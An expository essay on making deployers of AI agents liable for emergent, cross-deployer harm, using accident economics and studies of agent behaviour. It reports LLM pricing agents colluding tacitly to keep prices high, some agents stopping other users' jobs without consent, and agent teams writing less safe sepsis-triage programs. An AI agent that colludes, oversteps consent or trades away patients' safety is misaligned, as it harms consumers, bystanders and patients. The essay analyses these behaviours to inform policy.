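# Making those who deploy AI agents bear the cost of harm that emerges between agents

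## What is an emergent harm, and why do deployers not pay for it?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by acting on its own, for example by placing orders, changing prices or booking appointments. Companies are using agents for more of this work, and their agents increasingly deal with those of suppliers, customers and rivals. Some of these dealings leave outsiders worse off even though every agent did roughly what its owner wanted, and the owners usually pay little or nothing for the loss. Whether they should pay, and which legal rule would make them, are questions for the economics of accidents, whose standard examples are cars, smoke and explosives.

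### Agents and the companies behind them

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) distinguishes agents from the language models they run on. A language model produces content on request. An agent takes an open-ended goal, such as earning a profit on a retail platform, makes a plan and carries it out with outside tools and little supervision. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, uses a more mechanical test, under which a system is an agent if it repeatedly plans a step, acts and observes the result.

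The deployer is the company or person who puts an agent to work and sets its tasks, permissions and scale. The developer builds the model or agent product that the deployer uses, and one company can be both. If a retailer rents a pricing agent from a software firm, and that firm licenses its model from an AI laboratory, the retailer is the deployer and the firm and the laboratory are both developers.

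Much legal writing would hold the developer liable first. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) give the usual argument that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost, and that users are badly placed to find a defect in an agent and may be unable to repair one. They also explain that developers resist liability because they cannot foresee how customers will use the product. This objection has some force when harm arises between agents, because there may be no defect to find, and the deployer decides how many agents to run and what they may do.

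### Harm without a culprit

Emergent harm arises from the interaction of several agents, and nobody can trace it to a fault in any one of them. Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why an investigator may fail to find the cause of a loss in a group of agents. The records may be incomplete. They may be complete, but the decisive step may be hard to pick out. Or there may be no decisive step, because many individually reasonable actions produced the loss together, which Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation. Better record-keeping can deal with the first two problems but not with diffuse causation, because the loss can then be attributed only to the group as a whole.

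Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that capable agents, each faithful to its own principal, can still produce disastrous results together, and that errors tolerable in one agent can compound across a network. A deployer may therefore test its agent thoroughly and correctly find nothing wrong with it, yet the agent may still contribute to harm when it interacts with others.

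The problem is milder when one deployer runs every agent. Reid and colleagues describe a company chatbot that forwards a contractor's travel request to a booking agent without a departure airport. The booking agent makes its usual assumption that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. The company pays for that ticket itself, can read both agents' logs and can change the format of the requests between them. If the mistake had hurt an outsider, the outsider would at least know whom to sue. None of this is true of cross-deployer harm, which is emergent harm among agents that belong to different deployers. Each company holds only its own logs, cannot inspect the other companies' agents and cannot redesign the whole system.

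Three cases of cross-deployer harm cover most of the ground.

In the pricing case, several sellers each tell an agent to maximize profit, and each agent learns by trial and error that rivals match a price cut and often follow a price rise. Prices settle above the competitive level, even though no seller asked for collusion and the agents never messaged each other.

In the overload case, the purchasing agents of many companies use one shared service, such as a supplier's ordering system, and each sends as many requests as are useful for its own task. Together they send more requests than the service can handle, so it slows or fails for everyone, including people who have no agent.

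In the chain case, one company's agent makes a small error, and other companies' agents accept the output and build on it. By the time a customer loses money, each later company can show that its agent handled its input reasonably.

The chain case is a borderline example of emergent harm, since someone with a complete set of records might be able to trace the harm to the agent that erred. It clearly fits the definition when no agent erred. For example, Reid and colleagues point out that two companies can exchange a correctly formatted message in which a field such as "deadline" means one thing to the sender and another to the receiver.

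It is uncertain how much of this already happens. Reid and colleagues concluded from conversations with companies in mid-2026 that few organizations deliberately connect agents to one another, and that public-facing agents mostly do narrow, closely guarded jobs. But major retailers already run pricing systems that react to rivals' live prices many times a day. A deployer can also enter a multi-agent system without choosing to, because a customer may send an agent to a service meant for people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found, in experiments with a shared budget, calendar or queue, that group outcomes were worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

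### Why the cost lands on others

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who take no part in it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the classic example, the economist Arthur Pigou's factory smoke, in its discussion of AI. The factory pays for its coal and labor, but the neighbors bear the cost of the dirt, so the factory produces more than it would if it had to bear that cost too. To internalize a cost is to bear it oneself and therefore take it into account when making decisions.

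*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to an agent that places an order. The order affects the vendor's book, a rival's revenue and perhaps the safety of workers, none of whom had a say in the delegation. But a rival who loses a sale to a better offer suffers from ordinary competition, which economists do not usually count as a social loss because somebody else gains what the rival loses. Similarly, in the pricing case, most of what buyers overpay goes to the sellers, and the net loss to society comes from the purchases that buyers give up.

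Markets sometimes make a business bear the cost of the harm it causes, even without legal liability. Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that if customers know the risk each restaurant poses, a careless restaurant loses business and so has reason to be careful even if nobody can sue it. The victims in the overload case are mostly strangers to the deployers, so they have no business to withdraw. Buyers in the pricing case are customers, but they gain little by switching sellers when every seller's price is high.

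Contracts have a similar gap. Gabison and Xian invoke the Coase theorem, which holds that parties can bargain to a sensible division of risk once the law has settled who has which rights. That may work between a developer and a deployer, who sign a contract anyway, but a person harmed by the agents of ten unknown companies has no contract with any of them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that such a person must look to the common law, the rules judges develop case by case, and may find no remedy there. It adds that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and digital technology, has left open how contractual terms interact with negligence and related doctrines when several agents are involved.

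That leaves a lawsuit, but liability law holds a party responsible only for losses it caused. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the example of a polluting firm in an area with many cases of cancer: the firm owes damages only for the cancers it caused. If it had to pay for every cancer in the area, it might close even though its product was worth more than the harm it did, so courts cannot simply drop the causation requirement. But when causation is diffuse, a victim may be unable to show that any particular party caused the loss.

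Hammond and colleagues identify two difficulties in assigning responsibility. It is often unclear who is responsible for a single agent, because neither its developer nor its user may have intended the harm or had reason to expect it. Even when that is clear, a court must still divide responsibility among many agents. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an agent learns a harmful strategy from thousands of others on a platform and its conduct may not be traceable to any one person's choices.

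*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that "an externality can be internalised only if it can be traced to an actor." This is roughly right for ordinary liability but too strong as a general statement, because a government can charge for the total harm, or regulate how every agent works, without tracing the harm to anyone. Much of the argument over emergent harm is about whether these substitutes are good enough.

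Deployers also have reasons not to bear the cost voluntarily. In the pricing case, they profit from the harm, which Reid and colleagues note falls on consumers and the integrity of the market. In the overload case, a company that holds its agents back soon loses out to companies that do not.

### Care, activity and the timing of rules

A company that did bear the cost could respond by being more careful or by doing less. Its care level is how much it spends on precautions for each agent or task, such as testing, spending limits, and having a human approve large orders. Its activity level is how many agents it runs and how much it lets them do. In Shavell's example, even a driver who takes every reasonable precaution puts pedestrians at some risk with each mile, so the total risk depends on how far the driver goes as well as how carefully.

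In symbols, let *x* be the spending on care each time a party engages in an activity, *p(x)* the probability that an accident follows, *h* the harm, *z* the number of times, and *b(z)* the benefit. Society does best when

*b(z) − z · (x + p(x) · h)*

is as large as possible. The right care level is the *x* that makes *x + p(x) · h* smallest. The right activity level is the point at which one more use brings a benefit just equal to that sum. A deployer that pays for none of the harm maximizes *b(z) − z · x* instead. It spends nothing on care for the sake of others, and it adds agents until one more would bring no benefit at all.

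The formula suits a car better than an AI agent because it makes the probability of harm depend on one party's care. The probability of emergent harm depends on the care and activity of all the deployers together.

Legal rules can act on these choices before harm occurs (ex ante) or after it (ex post). A speed limit acts ex ante, since it binds drivers whether or not anyone gets hurt. Damages after a crash act ex post, and they influence the driver only through the prospect of paying. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four factors: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether injurers could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. A company with too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause is judgment-proof, and the threat of damages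 does little to deter it. Victims of emergent harm are unlikely to sue, which weakens the case for liability. The knowledge factor is mixed, since each deployer knows its own agent best but no deployer sees the whole pattern.

The usual rule today is negligence, which is liability only for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. Five mechanisms could replace or supplement it:

- Strict liability makes a deployer pay for harm that its agents cause, whether or not it took reasonable care.
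- A mandatory design constraint is a fixed technical rule that an agent, or the market in which it acts, must satisfy, such as a cap on requests per minute.
- Insurance moves the cost of a deployer's liability to an insurer, who can charge careful deployers less.
- A compliance-by-design duty obliges a company to find, reduce and document risks when it builds and runs a system, but leaves the means to the company.
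- Ex ante certification requires a regulator or independent body to approve an agent before anyone deploys it.

Liability insurance depends on the rest of the law, because a deployer that owes nothing for emergent harm has no liability to insure.

### Ten deployers and a shared service

To illustrate the incentives, suppose ten deployers each run one agent on a shared service. Each unrestrained agent adds $10,000 a year to outsiders' losses. A deployer can restrain its agent, for instance by limiting its requests, at a cost of $4,000 a year. Everyone can see the total loss, but not whose agents caused it. If the total is $70,000, they can work out that seven agents ran unrestrained, but not which seven.

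| Agents restrained | Cost to deployers | Loss to outsiders | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| 5 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

If no deployer is liable for anything, each pays 4 if it restrains its agent and nothing if it doesn't, whatever the other nine do. So no deployer restrains its agent, and outsiders lose 100. Restraining all ten agents would cost 40 and prevent the whole loss, a net saving of 60.

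A saving of 60 is large enough for a bargain to benefit both sides. Outsiders could pay each of the ten deployers 5 to restrain its agent, spending 50 in all to avoid a loss of 100. But the outsiders would have to find one another, split the cost and rely on promises they cannot check. A deployer could take the money, leave its agent unchanged and blame one of the other nine.

Deployers may still leave their agents unrestrained even when the harm falls on the deployers themselves, as it partly does when a shared service fails. If the ten deployers split the whole loss equally, an unrestrained agent costs its own deployer only 1 of the 10 it adds, which is still less than the 4 that restraint costs. So nobody restrains their agent, and each deployer loses 10, when each would have lost only 4 if all had restrained theirs.

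The example assumes that each deployer runs exactly one agent, so deployers choose only how much care to take, and their level of activity is fixed. It also assumes that the source of the harm is hidden. This fits the pricing case fairly well, but in the overload case the service's operator may have logs that show who sent what, unless the agents arrive through shared accounts or intermediaries.

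The example's largest simplification is that every unrestrained agent adds the same 10, however many others there are. Real emergent harm is often not linear like this. Suppose instead that the service copes with five unrestrained agents but fails at the sixth, at a loss of 100. Five deployers can then prevent the loss by restraining their agents, at a total cost of 20. If all ten agents run unrestrained, one deployer that restrains its agent prevents none of the loss, but if exactly six do, any one of their deployers could prevent all of it. There is therefore no fixed amount of harm that a given agent adds, and even an investigator with perfect records could not find one.

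## What happens when many agents interact?

The ten-deployer example is based on the assumption that agents can harm outsiders together. Most of the evidence that they do comes from simulated markets and workplaces. The evidence from real markets is mostly about prices and involves software older than today's agents.

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. Conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, as in a market. They also list seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Agents may hold private information or be unable to make promises that others trust. Small changes may spread through a network, and agents that adapt to one another may set off feedback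 loops. Competition may favor badly behaved agents, a group may acquire abilities or goals that no member has, and attackers may exploit the connections between agents.

This classification leaves out who owns the agents, which matters a great deal for liability. Agents with a common goal often have one owner, while conflict (as in the overload case) and collusion (as in the pricing case) more often involve several companies.

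### Pricing agents

Economists measure collusion between two reference points. At the competitive price, no seller can gain in the current period by changing its price while the others keep theirs. At the monopoly price, the sellers together earn as much as a single owner of them all would. If π is the average profit per seller, the profit gain is

*Δ = (π − π at the competitive price) / (π at the monopoly price − π at the competitive price)*

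so 0% means competition and 100% a perfect cartel.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two sellers' programs compete in a simulated market with 15 possible prices. The programs learned by a method called Q-learning. Each kept a table of how well each price had worked, given the two prices set in the previous period, and chose the best entry more and more often. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%.

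The sellers' programs had learned something close to the threat that holds a human cartel together, so their high prices were not simply a result of learning badly. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and prices then climbed back to the old level. Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish a cut, priced almost competitively, as did programs that put little weight on future profit.

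The weak point was how long the programs took to settle. In the middle of the tested range, they needed 850,000 periods on average, which is 97 years at one price an hour, although prices began to rise much earlier.

German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) could not observe which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's pricing pattern. Because stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, they used adoption decisions made at the brands' headquarters to isolate the software's effect. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and co-authors estimated that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with a local rival. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one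 adopted and rose by 28% if both did.

A station without rivals gained nothing from the software, which counts against the innocent explanation that the software is simply better at finding the right price. Where there were two stations, either could have prevented the whole increase in margins by not adopting the software, just as any one of six deployers could prevent the failure of a service that fails only when six agents are unrestrained. But that station would have given up its share of the extra margin, and it may not have known whether its rival had adopted the software.

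Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they need no training in the particular market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues for 300 periods, with instructions to maximize long-run profit. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales, and wrote plans for itself to read in the next period. With production costs of 1, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

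Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two instructions. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and led to profits close to the monopoly level. The second mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more, and led to lower prices, averaging 1.69, that were still well above the competitive level. In February 2026 they reran the market with the first instruction and GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain about 43%, less than with GPT-4 but still far from competition.

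A seller would have had trouble predicting this. Fish and colleagues describe a seller who asks the model whether it will collude and is firmly told that it won't. Testing the agent alone would also have been reassuring, since GPT-4 quickly found the best price when it had no competitors.

Careful wording of agents' instructions does not reliably prevent collusion either. In theory, sellers who care less about the future collude less, so Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit. Prices hardly moved, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. Replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war raised its next price by about 5% of the monopoly markup.

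The sellers described above all used the same model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) built markets of four sellers using the cheapest versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, and ran each of 11 combinations 20 times. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 79% with Claude, 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. It was negative with GPT because prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away. The GPT sellers earned less than they would have under competition, so their deployers would have had a selfish reason to replace them.

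The mixed markets are more troubling for a deployer that wants to behave well. When two DeepSeek sellers faced two Gemini sellers, the DeepSeek sellers' profit gain was 87%. The Gemini sellers opened every run at 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then mostly stopped reacting to rivals. The DeepSeek sellers settled on prices a few cents lower and took more of the customers. A company that had tested DeepSeek agents only against copies of themselves would have seen fairly competitive prices and learned little about how the agents would behave in a mixed market.

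The Gemini sellers in that market, whose agents had kept the price up, had a profit gain of only 59%. Lee points out that holding the firm that led prices up liable would therefore target the one that gained least, while targeting the biggest winner would mean penalizing a follower that never raised its price. The exact ranking of models will not last, and most of the effects of mixing lose statistical significance once Lee corrects for testing seven mixtures. But it is hard to see how any deployer could have predicted the outcome from its own agent alone.

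Restoring competition would cost each of Lee's four sellers about three-fifths of its profit. Each earns 0.20 per period at the monopoly price and 0.08 at the competitive price.

If only one seller cuts its price to 1.50, however, while the other three stay at the monopoly price, its profit rises to 0.34 until they respond. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their price only about one time in five when a rival newly undercut them. A more capable agent might therefore have brought prices down and profited, at least for a while. But it could equally have learned to keep prices high because that was profitable, and the GPT-5.2 result suggests that greater ability does not necessarily lead to lower prices.

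*Institutional AI* (2026) tested ways to prevent collusion more directly, in simulated markets where two sellers choose quantities instead of prices. Lee reports that banning collusion in the agents' instructions did not reduce it, but enforcement from outside did.

### Agents that share a resource

Paliskara and colleagues ran 77 simulated scenarios in which agents acting for different people shared one resource. They compared these agents with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, and used up to five models in each setting. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of AI computing that was too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible total.

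| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can message each other | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

Many agents did nothing. In groups of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action, but in groups of sixteen only 10% did. GPT and Qwen agents had a different fault. They stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, which makes penalizing it harder to justify. The owner of a stopped job has a clear complaint and can identify who caused the harm, but the larger loss came from a failure to set priorities, which no one was responsible for doing.

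An extra agent with no jobs of its own, told to direct the others toward the most valuable work, improved results at every group size. In groups of four and eight, it did better than the coordinator. If the agents belonged to different companies, though, somebody would have to appoint such a leader and the other agents would have to obey it.

A remedy built into the shared system needs less agreement. In another setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one agent often checked out before reading what the others had sent. In at least 94% of completed runs, someone had sent the key request to the agent that checked out, but that agent had the message in view in only 47% to 67% of them. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these cases succeeded, compared with 46%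 when they were rerun without the check. The operator of an ordering service could impose this check on every agent. A deployer could build it into its own agent, but that helps only when that agent places the order.

A deployer can sometimes improve results by changing its own agents' instructions. At a simulated clinic with a full calendar, agents for urgent patients often settled for a waiting list or a later day. Telling these agents to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and book before ending the call raised Opus 5's success rate from 70% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Success also required that the routine patient who had to make way get a new appointment.

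*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an even cheaper fix, which is to give each agent a different random number. Agents built on the same model tend to react alike to the same information, which is a handicap when they need to spread out. In the experiment, groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. With a model called Sol, groups completed an average of 6.00 jobs when the agents received no number, 5.12 when all nine received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. Agents picked the most common option equally often whether their numbers matched or differed, but with different numbers, members of the same group no longer all picked it together. The numbers had no effect on another model, Haiku, which chose the same option every time. A deployer could give its agent a random number at almost no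 cost, but would gain little if everyone else's agents still acted alike.

Most of the losses in these experiments fell on the agents' own users. The experiments therefore resemble the version of the ten-deployer example in which deployers split the loss among themselves, and they provide little evidence about how agents treat strangers. The coordinator can manage a shared budget well, but it is also an unrealistic remedy for rivals, because having one agent set prices for every seller in a market would amount to a cartel.

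### Agents on one team

Harm can also emerge inside a single deployer's team of agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance the two goals. In some runs, one agent did all the work. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that ran on the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

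With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to keep out misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A deployer therefore cannot predict a team's behavior from a test of one agent, or even from a test of a team on another task.

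Since the two goals conflicted, programs that missed more cases also cost less to run. The teams made a trade-off that was worse for patients than the one the same model made when it worked alone, rather than simply failing at the task.

The main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they noticed missed cases, they were less likely to fix them because the fault was outside their own part of the work. These behaviors accounted statistically for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker on the recommender task. For both tasks, Srinivasan and colleagues relied on another AI model to identify the behaviors in the agents' records.

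Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system also failed to close the gap on the sepsis task. Teams did best when one agent had that responsibility and could change any file, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Together these steps brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's level with every model, and the recommender teams with all but one.

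All the models came from one developer, Anthropic, so it is uncertain how large the effect is in other developers' models. The remedy consists of a few instructions and some extra computing, and a deployer can use it without anyone's permission. But the patients are still outsiders, so the deployer may need the threat of liability before it acts.

### From simulations to real cases

All of these results except those from petrol stations come from simulations, which can show that a kind of harm is possible and how it arises, but not how common or costly it is. Simulations may overstate the harm, because real sellers face new competitors and changing demand, and their managers may step in when prices look odd. They may also understate it. Fish and colleagues let their agents communicate only through prices, but they mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents with other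 channels used them to collude.

Other field studies point to higher prices. Lee's review includes Musolff (2022), who found pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with collusion, and Brown and MacKay (2023), who found that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others. This second result limits what we can conclude from the petrol stations, because a seller that doesn't adopt the technology does not always keep prices down. Outside retail, the best-known case is the 2010 flash crash, in which many firms' trading programs deepened a sudden fall in US share prices.

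Agents built on language models have caused real harm too. Paliskara and colleagues cite two incidents from 2026, one at the AI company Hugging Face and one in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. In both, the agents were working toward a shared goal, so neither was a case of cross-deployer harm. The petrol stations remain a much better-documented example of cross-deployer harm than anything involving language models.

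This does not show that such harm is rare. Calvano and colleagues note that collusion is hard to detect from market outcomes and that firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works. Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

The studies differ most in how much a single deployer could have done:

| Harm | Who could see it coming | Who could prevent it | Could one deployer do it alone? |
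|---|---|---|---|
| High prices among rival sellers (cross-deployer) | Whoever tests different sellers' agents together | The sellers jointly, or an outside enforcer | Sometimes, as in a two-station market, but it gives up extra profit |
| Waste or failure of a shared resource (cross-deployer) | The operator of the resource, if it keeps logs | The operator, or a leader whom all the agents obey | Only in part, since the result also depends on other deployers' agents |
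| Unsafe work by one company's team (within-team) | The deployer, by testing the whole team | The deployer | Yes, with a safety lead and written requirements |

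## Would strict liability make deployers careful?

Liability is most likely to work when a single deployer's agents harm outsiders, as the hospital sepsis programs could have, because the victims know whom to sue and the deployer can prevent the harm on its own. Shavell's 1980 model starts from this situation. In its simplest version, only the injurer can reduce the risk, courts make no mistakes and cost nothing to run, and everyone is risk neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome.

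### Care and activity under two rules

Suppose a manufacturer runs agents that search online marketplaces for counterfeits of its goods and report the sellers. A mistaken report closes an honest shop for several weeks and costs its owner $100,000. The manufacturer can let the agents report on their own, have an employee check a sample of the reports, or have employees check them all. The table gives the yearly cost of each choice per agent, in thousands of dollars.

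| Care | Cost of care | Chance of a mistaken closure | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Check a sample | 3 | 4% | 4 | 7 |
| Check everything | 8 | 1% | 1 | 9 |

Checking a sample is best for society because it has the lowest total of care and harm. Checking everything would prevent more closures, but it would add 5 in care and save only 3 in harm. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for both, so it also prefers to check a sample.

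A negligence rule leads the manufacturer to the same choice for a different reason. Suppose the court regards checking a sample as reasonable care. A manufacturer that checks a sample pays 3 and owes nothing if an honest shop closes anyway. If it takes no care, it saves the 3 but can expect to pay 10 in damages. Checking everything would cost 5 more than checking a sample, with no further reduction in what it owes.

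The same reasoning works for any numbers. With *x*, *p(x)* and *h* as before, let *x\** be the spending on care that makes *x + p(x) · h* smallest, and suppose the court adopts it as the standard. A deployer that meets the standard pays *x\**. One that falls short pays *x + p(x) · h*, which is at least *x\* + p(x\*) · h* and therefore more than *x\**. So the deployer meets the standard.

The manufacturer runs more agents under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the first agent brings in 20, and further agents bring in 12, 8, 5 and 2. With sample checks, each agent costs society 7, so three agents are best. Under strict liability, the manufacturer bears all 7 and stops at three. Under negligence, it bears only 3 and the shops bear the other 4, so it adds a fourth agent, which brings in 5 but costs society 7.

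| Rule | Care | Agents | Manufacturer's profit | Shops' unpaid losses | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | 5 | 47 | 50 | −3 |
| Negligence | Check a sample | 4 | 33 | 16 | 17 |
| Strict liability | Check a sample | 3 | 19 | 0 | 19 |

Most of the improvement comes from care, which both rules produce, and strict liability adds only 2. But agents are cheap to copy, so a deployer may have many tasks that are barely worth doing. If the manufacturer had twenty more tasks worth 5 each, it would use agents for all of them under negligence, and the net benefit of 17 would become a loss of 23. Under strict liability, it wouldn't use agents for any of the twenty.

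To correct this under negligence, a court would have to decide how many agents it was reasonable to deploy, which would require knowing what each one earned. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* also points to the harm that remains after reasonable care, and questions on that basis whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Courts may not know what reasonable care for an AI agent is. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, norms for AI safety are still emerging, which makes negligence harder to prove. Suppose a court accepts as reasonable care a filter that costs 1 and leaves an 8% chance of a mistaken closure. The manufacturer buys the filter and does nothing more. The total cost to society is then 9 instead of 7.

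The opposite mistake does less damage here. If the court insists on checking everything, the manufacturer finds it cheaper to check a sample and pay damages, for 7, than to comply, for 8. It then behaves exactly as it would under strict liability. (A standard that was only slightly too strict would make it overspend.)

Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to answer this question. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, counts that as an advantage in a field as technical as AI. But strict liability loses its effect more easily than negligence when victims don't sue or don't recover all they lost. In the example, strict liability leads the manufacturer to check a sample only if victims collect more than half of their losses on average, while negligence does so if they collect more than 30%. The threshold is lower under negligence because spending 3 on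 care frees the manufacturer from paying any damages, whereas under strict liability it only reduces them.

For emergent harm, this sensitivity may matter more than badly chosen standards, because many victims will never find out whose agents hurt them. If victims collected 40% of their losses, the manufacturer under strict liability would take no care and run four agents, for a net benefit of 5, while the net benefit under negligence would still be 17.

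Both rules have difficulty with harm that nobody expects. A deployer is generally not negligent if it could not have foreseen the harm. Strict liability makes it pay anyway, but cannot lead it to take a precaution it does not know it needs. The prospect of paying may still lead it to run fewer agents or spend more on finding out what they do. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues for strict liability on the ground that AI's creators admit they do not know what their technology can do.

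Liability can also discourage a company from investigating its product's risks. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a company that tests its product and records the risks creates evidence for future plaintiffs. He expects strict liability to make this worse. For example, a developer might choose between offering a model through its own servers, which log every use, and publishing it for anyone to run. Publishing is riskier, but it also makes it harder for victims of a cyberattack to show which model the attacker used. A negligence rule can offset that advantage because a jury might find that publishing was careless, whereas strict liability doesn't consider how careful the developer was. A deployer could similarly avoid keeping logs, or run its agents through a shared account, to make harm harder to trace.

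Victims can often protect themselves too. An honest shop might keep invoices ready to prove its goods are genuine. If it could count on full compensation with or without them, it would have no reason to bother. The usual solution is a defense of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim collects less or nothing. With that defense, strict liability gives both sides a reason to be careful.

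Activity levels are harder to fix. When both sides take reasonable care, only the party that bears the remaining loss has a reason to reduce its activity. Shavell concluded that no ordinary liability rule leads both parties to the right level of activity. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) found in *Sharing Residual Liability* that splitting the remaining loss can be the best compromise when the two sides are about equally able to reduce the risk. That fits the overload case fairly well when the victims are also deployers, but it doesn't fit a bystander who has no agent to restrain.

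### The dispute over AI

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new regulation as a way to keep AI safe, so the choice of liability rule has become more pressing. Most of the debate is about developers and very large accidents, so some of the arguments apply poorly to deployers.

Weil, a law professor, thinks negligence cases are too narrow to control which risky activities people take on. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. Courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to ask AI companies whether they used well-established safety techniques, but not whether they should have built or released the system at all.

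If a company can meet the negligence standard with its existing technique, it gains little under negligence from inventing a better one. Under strict liability, any invention that reduces harm also reduces the damages the company pays. Weil adds that liability can work while experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Regulators need some agreement on the risk before they can write a rule, but damages depend on harm that has already happened.

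Ramakrishnan replies that courts do find an activity itself unreasonable. In a 1951 English case, a judge wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court accepted that a company could be negligent simply for selling a drug that was too dangerous for anyone to use. A jury could treat the release of a dangerous AI model the same way, and would have little sympathy for a developer that called the model's behavior unpredictable.

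This answer is convincing when a company makes one large decision, such as releasing a model, but less so when a deployer goes from 100 ordinary purchasing agents to 1,000. Each additional agent looks as harmless as the last, and Ramakrishnan accepts that hardly any judge would let a jury find a driver negligent for taking a longer route for the scenery. Weil's point about activity may therefore be stronger for deployers than for the developers he mostly writes about.

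Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. American courts mostly reserve it for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that advanced AI belongs in this category alongside blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is.

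Ramakrishnan identifies two obstacles. Courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to those who sell dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them. And under the most recent Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous. The first obstacle protects developers more than deployers, since deployers are the ones using the agents. The second protects both, and grows as more companies adopt agents.

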